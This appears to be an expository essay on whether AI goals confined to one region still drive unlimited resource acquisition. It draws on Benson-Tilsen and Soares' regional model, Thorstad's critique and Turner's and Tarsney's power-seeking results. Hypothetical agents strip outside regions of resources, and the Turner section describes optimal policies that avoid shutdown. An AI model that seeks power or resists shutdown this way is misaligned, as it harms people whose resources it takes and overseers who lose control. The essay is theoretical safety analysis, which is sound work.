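# Goals confined to one area that can still demand unlimited resources

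## What a local goal limits and what it leaves open

A local goal is one whose success depends only on the state of one limited region of space. An agent can care only about what happens in one building and still have reason to gather energy and matter from everywhere else, because what happens in the building depends on what arrives from outside. Local goals come up in the theory of artificial agents because they look like an easy way to limit what a powerful system does, but whether they work depends on where the system gets what it needs.

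### Where the score lies and where the means come from

An agent whose only goal is to have as many diamonds as possible in one warehouse gains nothing from having a diamond across the street. But it needs carbon for the diamonds, metal to build the presses, power to run them, and computing hardware to work out how to stack the stones. Very little of this will be in the warehouse at the start. The warehouse is the agent's home region, the region whose state determines the agent's score. Every other place is an outside region, which matters to the agent only as a source of means or threats. Drawing a tight line around the home region limits where diamonds count, but not how much carbon the agent brings in or from how far away.

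Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a small mathematical model that keeps the two locations apart. Their universe consists of n regions, each in some state s_i, and the agent's score for the whole is a sum with one term per region:

U = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

The agent counts as indifferent to a region when that region's term in its score stays the same whatever happens there. A local goal is the special case in which only one region's term, the home region's, can vary. The agent can still act in all n regions, and its actions in any of them can add to a single pool of resources. What it can do in the home region depends on how much of that pool it sends there, so outside regions can still provide useful resources even though what happens in them doesn't directly change the score.

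The model makes two simplifications, neither of which affects the point about suppliers. First, a history's value depends only on its final state, so a goal about duration fits only if the state of the region includes some record of elapsed time. Second, the model divides space into separate compartments, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no built-in borders between regions.

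The same split appears at the largest scale. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares what a very capable agent would do with distant galaxies under different goals. If the goal concerns things anywhere in space, the agent spreads out and pursues it wherever it goes. If the goal is spatially local, the agent ships matter and energy home, so the only useful galaxies are those from which a shipment can return before cosmic expansion makes the journey impossible. A local goal therefore shrinks the useful territory, but that territory still includes other galaxies.

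### How the agent chooses

Any argument about how many resources an agent will use has to assume something about how it chooses plans. The usual assumption, which comes from economics, is that the agent maximises expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the warehouse agent, it could be the number of diamonds on the shelves at the end. For each available plan, an expected-utility maximiser multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products. It then carries out the plan with the highest total. Given a choice between a certain 1,000 diamonds and a 60 per cent chance of 2,000 (with nothing otherwise), the warehouse agent takes the gamble, because 0.6 × 2,000 is 1,200.

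The case for expecting advanced machines to choose this way rests largely on the expected utility theorem, a microeconomic result that goes back to John von Neumann. The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, took it to show that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility or else be open to exploitation, losing resources without getting anything it values in return. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles burning fuel. He expected self-improving machines to look for such flaws in themselves and fix them when the repair did not take too many resources. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was more guarded. He pointed out that an agent with somewhat inconsistent probabilities loses little if it does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, and may save itself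 some thinking. The expected-utility maximiser is probably best treated as an idealisation, and conclusions about it apply to an actual system only as far as the system resembles it.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The resources he meant were space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and having more of them helps with almost any goal.

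Bostrom gave the name instrumental convergence to the general idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, because those means raise the chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations. He disliked the word "drive", which suggests a felt urge like those people have. Most people file tax returns because their other aims require it, without feeling any drive to do so. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* makes the same point with air travel, where every passenger has bought a ticket but needn't value tickets for their own sake. Likewise, the warehouse agent will collect carbon and electricity if the plan with the most expected diamonds involves collecting them, even if its utility function has no term for either.

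Researchers disagree about how far the convergence thesis holds. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires. He found several biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping present desires. Such biases are weaker than a rule that nearly every agent follows. But the thesis is about most goals in a large space of possible goals, and the dispute is over how large a share "most" is. That dispute doesn't have to be settled to assess a particular goal, such as diamonds in a warehouse, because we can work out directly whether more resources would improve that goal's score.

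### The three limits of a task

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who wrote much of Arbital, defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a limited part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. A local goal limits only the space. For example, "as many diamonds as possible in this warehouse" sets no deadline and no amount of work after which more would be pointless.

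A local goal limits the region where results count, but not where the agent may act to achieve them. Yudkowsky's definition concerns the part of space in which the agent has to work to do as well as it can. If the best way to fill the warehouse involves a mine on another continent, then on a strict reading the goal fails the test of space as well. The table below uses the generous reading, which requires a limit only on the region where results count.

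| Goal | Limit on space | Limit on time | Limit on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible, anywhere | no | no | no |
| As many sand crabs as possible in North America | yes, a continent | no | no |
| As many diamonds as possible in one warehouse | yes, a building | no | no |
| One button kept pressed for as long as possible | yes, a few centimetres | no | no |
| One cauldron full by one o'clock | yes | yes | no |

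The middle three rows have the same pattern of answers, even though their home regions range from a continent to the width of a fingertip. Making the region smaller did not fill in the other columns. The sand-crab goal also shows how loosely people tend to state a limit on space. An outline on a map limits area but not height, so a designer who wants a bounded region has to specify a volume. Otherwise, "in North America" might or might not include a tower of crab tanks reaching into orbit.

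The rows differ in where extra effort could go. With crabs and diamonds, it can go into getting a larger number of them. A button is either pressed or not, so extra effort goes into keeping it pressed for longer or with more certainty. The cauldron has a deadline, so extra effort can't go into keeping it full for longer, but it can still go into making sure it is full. A broomstick with plenty of water and a slight doubt about whether the cauldron is full can always pour in another bucket before one o'clock.

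A designer can limit a goal in space or time by writing a region or a date into the description of what counts. Effort, however, is limited only if, beyond some finite amount, more resources no longer improve the score at all. That point is called saturation. A description of the home region is not enough to determine whether a goal saturates, because that also depends on what the agent can do with resources and how sure it can become of the result.

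Arbital describes an exception to resource-seeking with the same structure. An agent would probably gather only the minimum resources it needed if it could satisfy its goals in bounded space and time with bounded effort, and if its utility function also included an impact penalty, which lowers the score for side effects on the rest of the world. According to Arbital, the exception requires both properties, and either is unlikely to arise unless engineers build it in.

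### One more joule

Arbital also offers an exact condition under which a goal calls for every available joule, the joule being the standard unit of energy. It is sufficient that for every plan with a given expected utility there is another plan that uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. In symbols, for every plan π_i there is a plan π_j, using one more joule, with

E[U | π_j] > E[U | π_i]

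The agent's best plan must use every joule it can reach. If it left one unused, the condition would guarantee a better plan that uses that joule, so the original plan would not be the best. If the supply is finite, the condition can apply only to plans that leave some energy unused, because no plan can use more than the whole supply.

The condition compares the expected utilities of plans, regardless of where the utility is located. A plan's expected utility is one number, whether the things that contribute to it are spread over a thousand galaxies or kept in one building. Arbital's list of goals that meet the condition includes paperclips, diamonds, a flourishing intergalactic civilisation, and a single pressed button, which is about as local as a goal can be.

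Nor does the condition require that utility can grow without end. It asks for an improvement at each step and sets no minimum size for it. Suppose the warehouse agent wants only that one particular diamond still be there tomorrow, with utility 1 if it is and 0 if it is not, and suppose each extra unit of resources halves the chance of losing it, starting from an even chance after the first unit. The expected utilities then run

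1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, …

After ten units the figure is about 0.999, and after twenty it is about one part in a million short of 1. It never reaches 1, and every plan in the series has a better one after it, which makes the goal unbounded in the sense that matters for spending. A utility function with a firm ceiling can produce an unbounded goal as long as the agent approaches the ceiling without reaching it. If the agent could reach the ceiling with, say, the eleventh unit, the goal would no longer be unbounded and the twelfth unit would have no use.

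The condition compares whole plans, so it already accounts for the effort of fetching a joule, and a joule that uses up more diamonds to collect than it yields does not satisfy it. The comparison must also be with the best alternative available. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who could reach San Francisco with a $20,000 ticket. The ticket beats staying at home, but that is no reason to buy it when somebody else sells a seat for $400. Similarly, to show that the warehouse agent will gather more carbon, one has to show that no plan without the extra carbon does better, not just that extra carbon would be useful. The condition also concerns the total over the whole plan, so it does not require the agent to grab whatever is nearest at every moment. Arbital notes that a paperclip maximiser would not tear down a working paperclip factory for scrap, at least until the factory had made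 all the clips it was going to make.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An agent that assigns two plans exactly equal utility might still choose the one that uses more resources, since nothing in its utility function counts against doing so. This possibility comes up again below in connection with rounding.

### When spending stops

An agent can stop well before its resources run out if using each unit lowers its utility. The following calculation uses round numbers for illustration; nobody has measured how much a machine of this kind gains from more resources. Let R be the number of units the agent uses, V(R) the expected utility they bring, and c the utility it gives up for each unit. The agent gains by using another unit as long as that unit adds more than c to V. It stops where the slope of V has fallen to c.

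The warehouse agent's utility function contains only diamonds, so the price of a unit in money does not matter to it. Getting a unit has a downside for the agent only if it reduces the number of diamonds the agent can expect in some other way, for instance because the trip burns fuel that could have run a press. Clearing a forest on the way to the coal seam does not reduce the agent's utility.

Suppose first that returns fall off exponentially, with V(R) = 1 − e^(−kR), where k sets how quickly the score approaches its ceiling of 1. The slope is k·e^(−kR). Setting this equal to c and solving for R gives

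R = ln(k/c)/k

provided that k is larger than c; otherwise even the first unit is not worth buying. Suppose next that returns fall off more slowly, with V(R) = 1 − 1/R, starting from R = 1. The slope is 1/R², and the agent stops at R = c^(-1/2). Suppose finally that returns do not fall off, so that each unit adds the same amount. Then the slope is constant, and as long as it exceeds c there is no stopping point.

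| Expected utility from R units | c = 10^-3 | c = 10^-12 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−R), that is, k = 1 | stops at about 7 | stops at about 28 | never stops |
| 1 − 1/R | stops at about 32 | stops at 1,000,000 | never stops |
| R (each unit adds 1) | never stops | never stops | never stops |

Between the second column and the third, the cost of a unit falls by a factor of a billion, which multiplies spending by four on the exponential curve and by more than 30,000 on the slower one. Both curves have the same ceiling and steeply diminishing returns. The amount spent depends mostly on how fast the returns diminish, so knowing only that they diminish should reassure us very little.

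The choice of unit also matters. Twenty-eight joules is very little energy, but the unit in Arbital's button example is a star, and 28 stars is a great deal. Changing k while keeping the same unit has a similar effect. With k at one in a million and c still at 10^-12, the exponential curve calls for almost 14 million units instead of 28.

There is nonetheless a general bound for any score that cannot rise by more than 1. Such a rise can never justify a total cost above 1, so if each unit of resources has a fixed positive cost c, the agent stops by 1/c units at the latest, whatever the shape of the curve. At c = 10^-12, that limit is a trillion units. If the cost is zero, the bound disappears, and all three curves keep rising as long as resources remain. Bostrom attaches this proviso to his example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, whose acquisition could be unlimited if it faced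 "no relevant cost".

Exponential discounting does not make an agent stop acquiring resources if it would otherwise continue forever. Bostrom finds this for an agent whose resources, limited by the speed of light, can grow only polynomially. Resources that arrive late are worth very little to this agent now, but the resources it would spend on sending out a probe 100 million years from now are discounted by the same factor as the gains from sending it. The factor therefore cancels out of the stopping rule, leaving only a constant for the delay between spending and receiving. This constant can reduce the total the agent acquires. If the delay cuts the value of the gain to a thousandth, an agent with the exponential curve with k = 1 and c = 10^-12 stops at about 21 units instead of 28.

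### When no plan is best

When using resources carries no penalty, the best plan depends on the supply. If the agent can reach only a finite amount, each of the three curves is highest at the far end, so there is a best plan, and it uses everything. If the supply is infinite, there is no best plan because every plan has a better one. An expected-utility maximiser is defined as an agent that carries out the plan with the highest expected utility, so in this case the definition doesn't specify any behaviour.

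Bernard Bolzano proved in the 1830s that a continuous function on a closed and bounded range always reaches a maximum. The range from zero to infinity is not bounded, so a function on it may have no maximum. For example, 1 − e^(−R) rises toward 1 as R grows but never reaches it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that every set in their model is finite, specifically to rule out infinite sets of strategies. This guarantees that a best strategy exists, so they can define their agent as one that takes it.

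Philosophers have been less willing to rule out the infinite cases. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) treat a ban on infinitely many options, or on utilities without an upper bound, as a last resort. Among the puzzles they cite is John Pollock's EverBetter wine, which improves forever with age, so an immortal owner has no best day to drink it. In a puzzle of their own, a man in Purgatory is offered two more days in Heaven later in exchange for one more day in Hell now, and the offer is repeated every evening. Each deal is worth taking, but because he takes them all, he spends eternity in Hell.

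The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) describes a version closer to an agent gathering resources. At each moment the agent can either produce some value, which ends the process, or wait for the chance to produce more. An optimiser always waits, so it never produces anything. An agent that settles for a good enough amount may stop at some point, but if it judges one moment at a time it may also keep waiting, because a good enough amount will still be available tomorrow. The entry's proposed solution is to judge whole strategies, which rules out waiting for ever because that strategy yields nothing and so is not good enough.

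The warehouse agent would fall into this trap only if using its resources prevented it from gathering more. It can stack diamonds while the next shipment is on its way, so it can have a full warehouse and a growing fleet at the same time. Its supply is also finite, as far as anyone knows, because the expansion of the universe puts all but a finite amount of matter permanently beyond reach. A local goal can draw on even less, because the matter has to be brought back. In the realistic case, therefore, a best plan exists, and it leaves no usable resources unused.

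Rounding in an agent's own arithmetic can end the series sooner. Computers store most fractional numbers to a fixed precision, and in the common 64-bit format the largest number below 1 is about 10^-16 less than 1. An agent that computes 1 − e^(−R) in this format gets exactly 1 once R passes 37 or so. Every larger plan then gets the same result, so the goal has saturated in the agent's calculations even if the true probability is still rising. On the slower curve, 1 − 1/R, rounding begins to hide the gain from a single extra unit when R is around 95 million, although a comparison with a much larger plan would still show a gain until R reached about 10^16.

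It would be risky to rely on this. If the programmer has the agent store the chance of failure, e^(−R), instead of the chance of success, the same 64 bits can distinguish plans up to about R = 745, because the format represents numbers near zero far more finely than numbers near 1. When plans tie, the agent also has no reason to prefer the one that uses fewer resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that their agent may have many optimal strategies and do not specify which one it follows. An agent that breaks ties at random could consume a galaxy for a gain it calculates to be zero.

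## Why an agent takes resources from places it does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their regional model to test the hope that a powerful agent would leave alone any part of the universe it has no interest in, such as the part where people live. A local goal is the hardest test of this idea, because the agent is interested in only one region. In the model, the agent takes resources from regions it is indifferent to whenever that raises its home region's score, and may take them even when it doesn't.

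### How the model runs

Time passes in steps. At each step the agent divides its pool of resources among the regions, and it may hold some back. What it sends to a region determines which actions it can take there. Each action then changes the state of the region, by a fixed rule that depends only on the action and the region's old state, and returns some resources to the pool. If R^t is the pool at step t, then

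R^(t+1) = (what the agent held back from R^t) + (what comes back from each region)

One action, HALT, needs no resources and is available everywhere, so the agent can always act. A plan is a full list of actions and allocations that ends with HALT in every region. The agent picks a plan whose final state has the highest utility.

"Resource" is meant broadly here. A furnace counts as one because owning it lets the agent turn ore into metal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by making the agent unable to affect a distant region until it has spent the resources for the journey.

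For the warehouse agent, one outside region might be a coal mine. The agent sends in digging machines and gets them back with a load of carbon. It does not care whether the mine ends up untouched, flooded or empty, so it acts there only for the sake of its pool of resources.

### Cheap lunches and free lunches

An action is *null* if it brings back nothing that the agent didn't send in. A null action in an outside region can't help a local goal, because the pool is the only link between that region and the home region. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least what it used and at least one returns something new. The mining plan is a cheap lunch if the machines come back in working order. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that doesn't require the agent to send anything in.

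A cheap lunch must give back the resources it uses, so a mine that uses up diesel and yields carbon does not qualify, however valuable the carbon is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer solar panels as an example, since panels take energy to make and later return it. But the definition applies to each time step separately, so the panels qualify only if a single step covers both building them and getting the energy back. The theorems don't cover exchanges and investments that fail this test, though an agent might well make them anyway.

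A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan doesn't need, while a free lunch is compatible with every plan.

### Some optimal plans and all optimal plans

By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to a region and has an optimal plan compatible with a cheap lunch there, then some optimal plan takes resources from the region. If that plan already does so, there is nothing to prove. If not, the agent can replace the plan's null actions in the region with the cheap lunch. Every step of the lunch returns what it used, so at each later step the pool contains everything it would have contained under the original plan, and the agent can carry out the rest of that plan unchanged. The other regions end in the same states, so the score stays the same and the new plan is also optimal.

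The original plan, which left the region alone, remains just as good, so Theorem 1 shows only that the agent has no reason to hold back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) shows more generally that adding options can't lower the best attainable expected value, but need not raise it, as long as the old options stay available at the same value and adding new ones carries no penalty.

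Theorem 2 gives a condition under which all optimal plans, not just some, take something from the region. Let u be the best score the agent can get from the other regions with no help from this one. The condition is that some plan for those regions scores more than u but needs extra resources, which a compatible cheap lunch in this region supplies in time. A plan that takes nothing from this region could run without it, so it can't score more than u. Combining the better plan with the cheap lunch does score more, so no plan that leaves the region alone is optimal. For example, if the warehouse agent can make 1,000 diamonds from its own stock and 1,500 with carbon from the mine, every optimal plan takes something from the mine.

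An agent "takes something" even if it takes only a single lump of coal. The taking can also be peaceful, since buying carbon gives the agent something it did not have before. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect such an agent to trade as long as it gains more from trade than it would from force. They think this would apply between humans and a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

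Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that cares a little about the region. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If the better plan scores more than u + Δ, every optimal plan still takes something from the region, because the agent gains more elsewhere than it could lose from even the worst damage there. If a designer makes the state of the mine matter to the warehouse agent by at most five diamonds, the agent still digs, because the carbon is worth 500. If the mine mattered by 500 diamonds or more, Theorem 3 would no longer apply, but the mine might still not be safe, because the agent may prefer a state other than the present one.

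### A universe made of bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region has m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It can burn at most one bit and flip at most one bit in each region per step. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

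In the paper's main case, the agent is indifferent to one region and cares about all the others. If the other regions start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal plan burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region the agent is indifferent to. With a local goal, the agent instead cares about one region and is indifferent to the rest. The numbers below illustrate that case and do not come from the paper.

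Let the home region have four bits, all 0, and let the agent start with no energy. Using only the home region, the agent can burn two bits and use the energy to set the other two, for a score of 2. Now add an outside region with four bits. The agent burns one outside bit at each of the first four steps, and from the second step on it uses the energy to set a home bit. After five steps, all four home bits are set, the score is 4, and every outside bit is X. Since 4 is more than 2, Theorem 2 applies, and in this case every optimal plan burns the whole outside region.

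With three outside regions, the agent has twelve bits to burn, but it needs only four because the home region has room for only four 1s. Burning the other eight would gain nothing, not even speed, because the agent can set only one home bit per step.

| Usable bits outside | Best score at home | Fewest outside bits needed for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
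| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, one outside bit adds nothing because burning it spares one home bit but leaves no energy to set that bit. The paper's result includes the words "all but one" for the same reason.

In the twelve-bit case, Theorem 2 doesn't apply to any of the three outside regions separately, because the other two hold enough energy. For each region, some optimal plan leaves it untouched. But Theorem 2 does apply if we treat the three as one large region, so no optimal plan leaves all of them untouched. An agent could therefore be certain to reach some outside region without being certain to reach any particular one.

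The agent also loses nothing by burning more than it needs. If it chose at random among the sets of outside bits it could burn without lowering its score, it would burn about six bits on average. A small penalty for each bit burned would reduce this to four.

Giving the outside regions a little weight in the agent's goal could lead it to change more of them. Suppose the twelve outside bits are all 0, and a designer who hopes to protect them makes each outside 1 worth a tenth of a home 1. The agent still burns four outside bits to fill the home region, then burns four more to set the last four to 1. All twelve outside bits have now changed, whereas the purely local goal required changing only four. If the outside bits had all started at 1, the agent would have burned four and kept eight, because the extra weight protects a region only to the extent that the agent already values its current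 state.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim more than this when they write that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, adds a useful condition that the agent must gain more from the resources than it loses by extracting them. The eight spare bits fail that test if extracting them loses the agent anything at all. The theorems prove that an agent with a local goal will take resources from elsewhere when doing so improves its score. For its use of resources to be unlimited, one more joule must always improve its score, and the theorems don't show that it does.

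No local goal in the model can require unlimited resources. The home region has a finite number of possible states, so the score has a finite number of possible values. The model is deterministic, so a plan either reaches a given value or doesn't. Past some finite amount, more resources can't improve the result. If a local goal does require unlimited resources, the reason must be something the model omits, such as a probability of success that can always be increased.

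### What the model leaves out

The agent in the model is in effect omniscient, since it knows the rules of every region and finds the best possible plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no real system could do this, and that the model may reveal little about what a limited algorithm would find. They still argue that if a perfect maximiser would find a way to strip a region of its resources, a powerful enough approximation to one very probably would too, if it could work out how. That seems right, although much depends on whether it could work out how. Omniscience can also make the agent seem to want fewer resources than a real one would, because an agent that already knows the best plan doesn't need extra computers to search for it.

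The regions are independent, so what happens in one can affect another only through the pool. Water from the flooded mine never reaches the warehouse, and nobody from across the street can break in. Other regions can supply resources but can't pose threats, so a local agent never needs to act in them to defend its own. *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* imagines a universe in two halves, with utilities that add across the halves, and argues that the danger from power-seeking depends partly on how the agent's environment is structured. In the regional model, a region where no action returns resources to the pool offers no cheap lunch, and the theorems then give no reason for the agent to act there.

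The agent stands outside the universe it acts on and has no body or hardware. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent its death only crudely, by stipulating that its actions stop having any effect if certain regions enter certain states. To represent computing power, they would let the agent act only once every hundred steps until it acquires the right resources. They call these devices somewhat ad hoc. The basic model leaves out the strong reason a warehouse agent would have to care what happened across the street if its computers were there.

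### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the theorems and doubts that they show much. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, remarks that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning, so it is no discovery that an agent will use up what it doesn't care about. His target is the argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. That argument needs more than the claim that resources help with many goals, and more than the claim that many agents will pursue them. It needs many agents to pursue them so far that success would be catastrophic. Theorem 3 shows at most that an agent will sometimes gain by moving resources out of a region people live in, which governments and firms do all the time. (Thorstad describes the agent as adding up utility over every step, while the original scores only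 the final state, but his objections don't depend on this.)

His point about degree applies fully to local goals. The agent that needs four bits out of twelve is consistent with every theorem in the paper, and it has no reason to interfere with most of the outside world.

Some of Thorstad's other objections apply differently when the goal is local. He notes that the weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model, presumably from human designers, and asks why they would give the human region a low weight when they could give it a high one. A designer who chooses a local goal deliberately sets every outside weight to zero, believing that this limits what the agent will do, so the low weight doesn't require carelessness or bad luck in training. Thorstad's objection then becomes a reason to avoid purely local goals, which is compatible with everything the model shows about them.

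Thorstad also complains of a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but with preferences too crude to register any reason against doing so. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) reports asking the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. One chatbot answer is weak evidence of how a system would act if it had the means, and an agent can understand an objection that its utility function gives no weight. Still, Thorstad is right about the scope of the result. A system that treats "fill the warehouse" as one concern among many does not have a local goal in the model's sense, even if the instruction mentions only the warehouse.

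Thorstad also doubts that the threat would survive simple repairs. One repair he suggests is to bound the utility function, which can make an agent that cares about two regions less inclined to rob one for the other. This does much less for a local goal, because the agent places no value on what it takes from elsewhere and can keep approaching the bound without ever reaching it. He also proposes that the agent estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². Suppose one plan yields 1,000 diamonds with γ at 0.99 and a second yields a million with γ at 0.01. Multiplying by γ gives 990 against 10,000, so the agent chooses the second plan. Multiplying by γ² gives about 980 against 100, so it chooses the first, but it would switch back if the second plan yielded a hundred million diamonds. Thorstad's third version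 avoids this problem by having the agent ignore every act whose γ falls below a threshold, as long as the agent's estimates are sound.

### What later theorems add

Thorstad directs much of his criticism at later theorems by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose model has no regions. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. They measure "most" by swapping a reward function's rewards among the states in different ways and comparing how many of the resulting versions favour each move. Shutdown usually puts the agent in a state it can never leave, so most versions favour avoiding shutdown.

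This adds a reason for self-preservation, which the regional model handles badly, but we can infer little from it about any particular local goal. If a state describes the whole universe, swapping rewards among states will usually turn the warehouse goal into one that depends on things outside the warehouse. A result that holds for most of those versions may not hold for the original. For example, an agent with a local goal loses nothing by shutting down if its home region is already in its best state and will stay there without help.

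The best reply to Thorstad is the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney agrees that the earlier theorems rest on narrow assumptions, including the regional model's rules for allocating resources, and sets out to prove something more general. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries (assignments of probabilities to outcomes) that the agent can bring about. One position gives more power than another if its set is wider.

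Tarsney defines four senses of "wider", two of which correspond roughly to Theorems 1 and 2. If the larger set of lotteries merely includes the smaller one, an expected-utility maximiser never does worse by choosing the larger set, but may be indifferent. If the larger set surrounds the smaller one on every side, the agent strictly prefers it, because the best lottery in the smaller set can be improved by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one without leaving the larger set. The agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get into the more powerful position.

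The proof works for any agent that prefers some outcomes to others, wherever those outcomes are, so it covers the warehouse agent. It doesn't cover an agent whose goal has saturated, meaning that the agent can already get its best outcome for certain. Such an agent can't make that outcome any more likely, and no larger set can surround a set that includes a certainty. In the Bit Universe, an agent with four usable bits outside the home region can fill that region for certain, and the other eight bits don't help it further.

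Tarsney notes that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so these two senses of "wider" will seldom rank them. His other two senses let one swap outcomes in the smaller set before comparing it with the larger. These rank more positions, but not all, and they concern only how likely an agent with unknown goals is to choose the wider set. He expects his results to be most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less informative about agents in a crowded world where pursuing power is risky. He doesn't claim to have shown that advanced AI is dangerous.

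Thorstad argues that we can't infer how much power an agent will seek until we know its goals and what it will count as satisfying them. This is a serious gap when the agent's goals are unknown. But the designer of a local goal has written it down, so we can work out what would satisfy it. Four empty bits require four units of energy. For a warehouse of diamonds, we first need to find out how many diamonds will fit.

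## Packing more of a quantity into a fixed space

The number of diamonds that fit in a warehouse depends on how small a diamond may be. A warehouse of a thousand cubic metres holds a trillion one-millimetre cubes. If the agent makes each edge a thousand times shorter, a billion times as many fit. A designer can avoid this by counting atoms instead of stones. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on how to specify the goal of making as much diamond as possible, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Because atoms take up room, a fixed space can hold only a limited number of them.

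But the entry defines the agent's utility as the total time that all carbon atoms spend bonded in this way over the whole history of the universe, rather than as that amount. This total keeps growing for as long as the diamond lasts, even after a warehouse is packed with diamond and the amount can't rise any further.

"As much as possible in this space" can refer to at least three kinds of quantity. A stock is how much is there at one moment, such as the tonnes of iron in a shed. A rate is how much happens there per second, such as the number of calculations a computer performs. A running total is how much has ever happened or been made there. A fixed space limits stocks and rates, though some of these limits are so high that they hardly restrict what the agent takes from outside. A running total can keep growing as long as time and supplies last.

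### Iron, and mass of any kind

The figures below are for a spherical home region with a radius of 5 m and a volume of about 524 cubic metres, roughly that of a house. They are illustrative calculations from standard constants and densities.

If the score is the mass of solid iron in the sphere, the agent can fit in about 4,100 tonnes at ordinary pressure. One small cargo ship could deliver that much. After that the sphere is full, and more iron can't improve the score.

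Even this limit can rise, because iron compresses. At the centre of the Earth, iron has a density of about 13 tonnes per cubic metre, and at that density the sphere would hold 6,800 tonnes. An agent scored by the tonne would have a reason to build huge presses outside the sphere. A designer could remove that reason by scoring the share of the volume that iron fills, which can't exceed 100 per cent.

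| What counts towards the score | Most the sphere can hold |
|---|---|
| Diamond at ordinary density | 1,800 tonnes |
| Solid iron at ordinary density | 4,100 tonnes |
| Iron as dense as at the Earth's centre | 6,800 tonnes |
| Matter as dense as the core of a neutron star | about 5 × 10^20 kg |
| Mass in any form | 3.4 × 10^27 kg |

The last row comes from gravity. A mass M forms a black hole if it lies entirely within its Schwarzschild radius, 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. Setting this radius equal to the radius R of the home region gives the largest mass that fits:

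M = Rc²/2G

For R = 5 m, this is about 3.4 × 10^27 kg, or roughly the mass of 560 Earths. Any more mass would make the black hole larger than the region. *Entropy Bounds and Holographic Dark Energy* (2025) states the same limit in terms of energy, saying that a system can have at most the energy of a black hole of the same size.

A solid ball would collapse a little before reaching this limit. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) explains that a solid sphere becomes unstable when its radius is still 9/8 of its Schwarzschild radius. The 5 m sphere would reach that point at about 500 Earth masses. Real matter would collapse far sooner, since no known material can withstand such densities. But if the score counts mass in any form, a collapse doesn't lower it. The new black hole is smaller than the home region, and the agent can keep adding mass to it until it fills the sphere.

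So mass does saturate as a goal, but the ceiling does very little to protect the rest of the solar system. The eight planets have a combined mass of about 2.7 × 10^27 kg. An agent that brought all of them into the sphere would still be short of the ceiling and would have to take the rest from the Sun. Whether it would go that far depends on what it would give up to haul the matter. Changing "iron" to "mass" in the goal raises the ceiling by a factor of nearly 10^21 without enlarging the home region.

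### Information

Stored information is also a stock, and physics appears to limit it too. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system's entropy S, which measures how many different states the system could be in, has an upper limit set by its size and energy. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) gives the limit, now called the Bekenstein bound, as

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

where R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, E its total energy including the energy of its mass, k Boltzmann's constant and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Dividing by k ln 2 converts the limit to bits. The 5 m sphere full of iron could hold at most about 5 × 10^50 bits by this formula. At the black-hole limit it could hold about 4 × 10^71, and black holes reach the bound exactly. The formula contains the energy as well as the radius, so an agent that wants to raise the limit on its memory without enlarging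 the region has to bring in more mass or energy.

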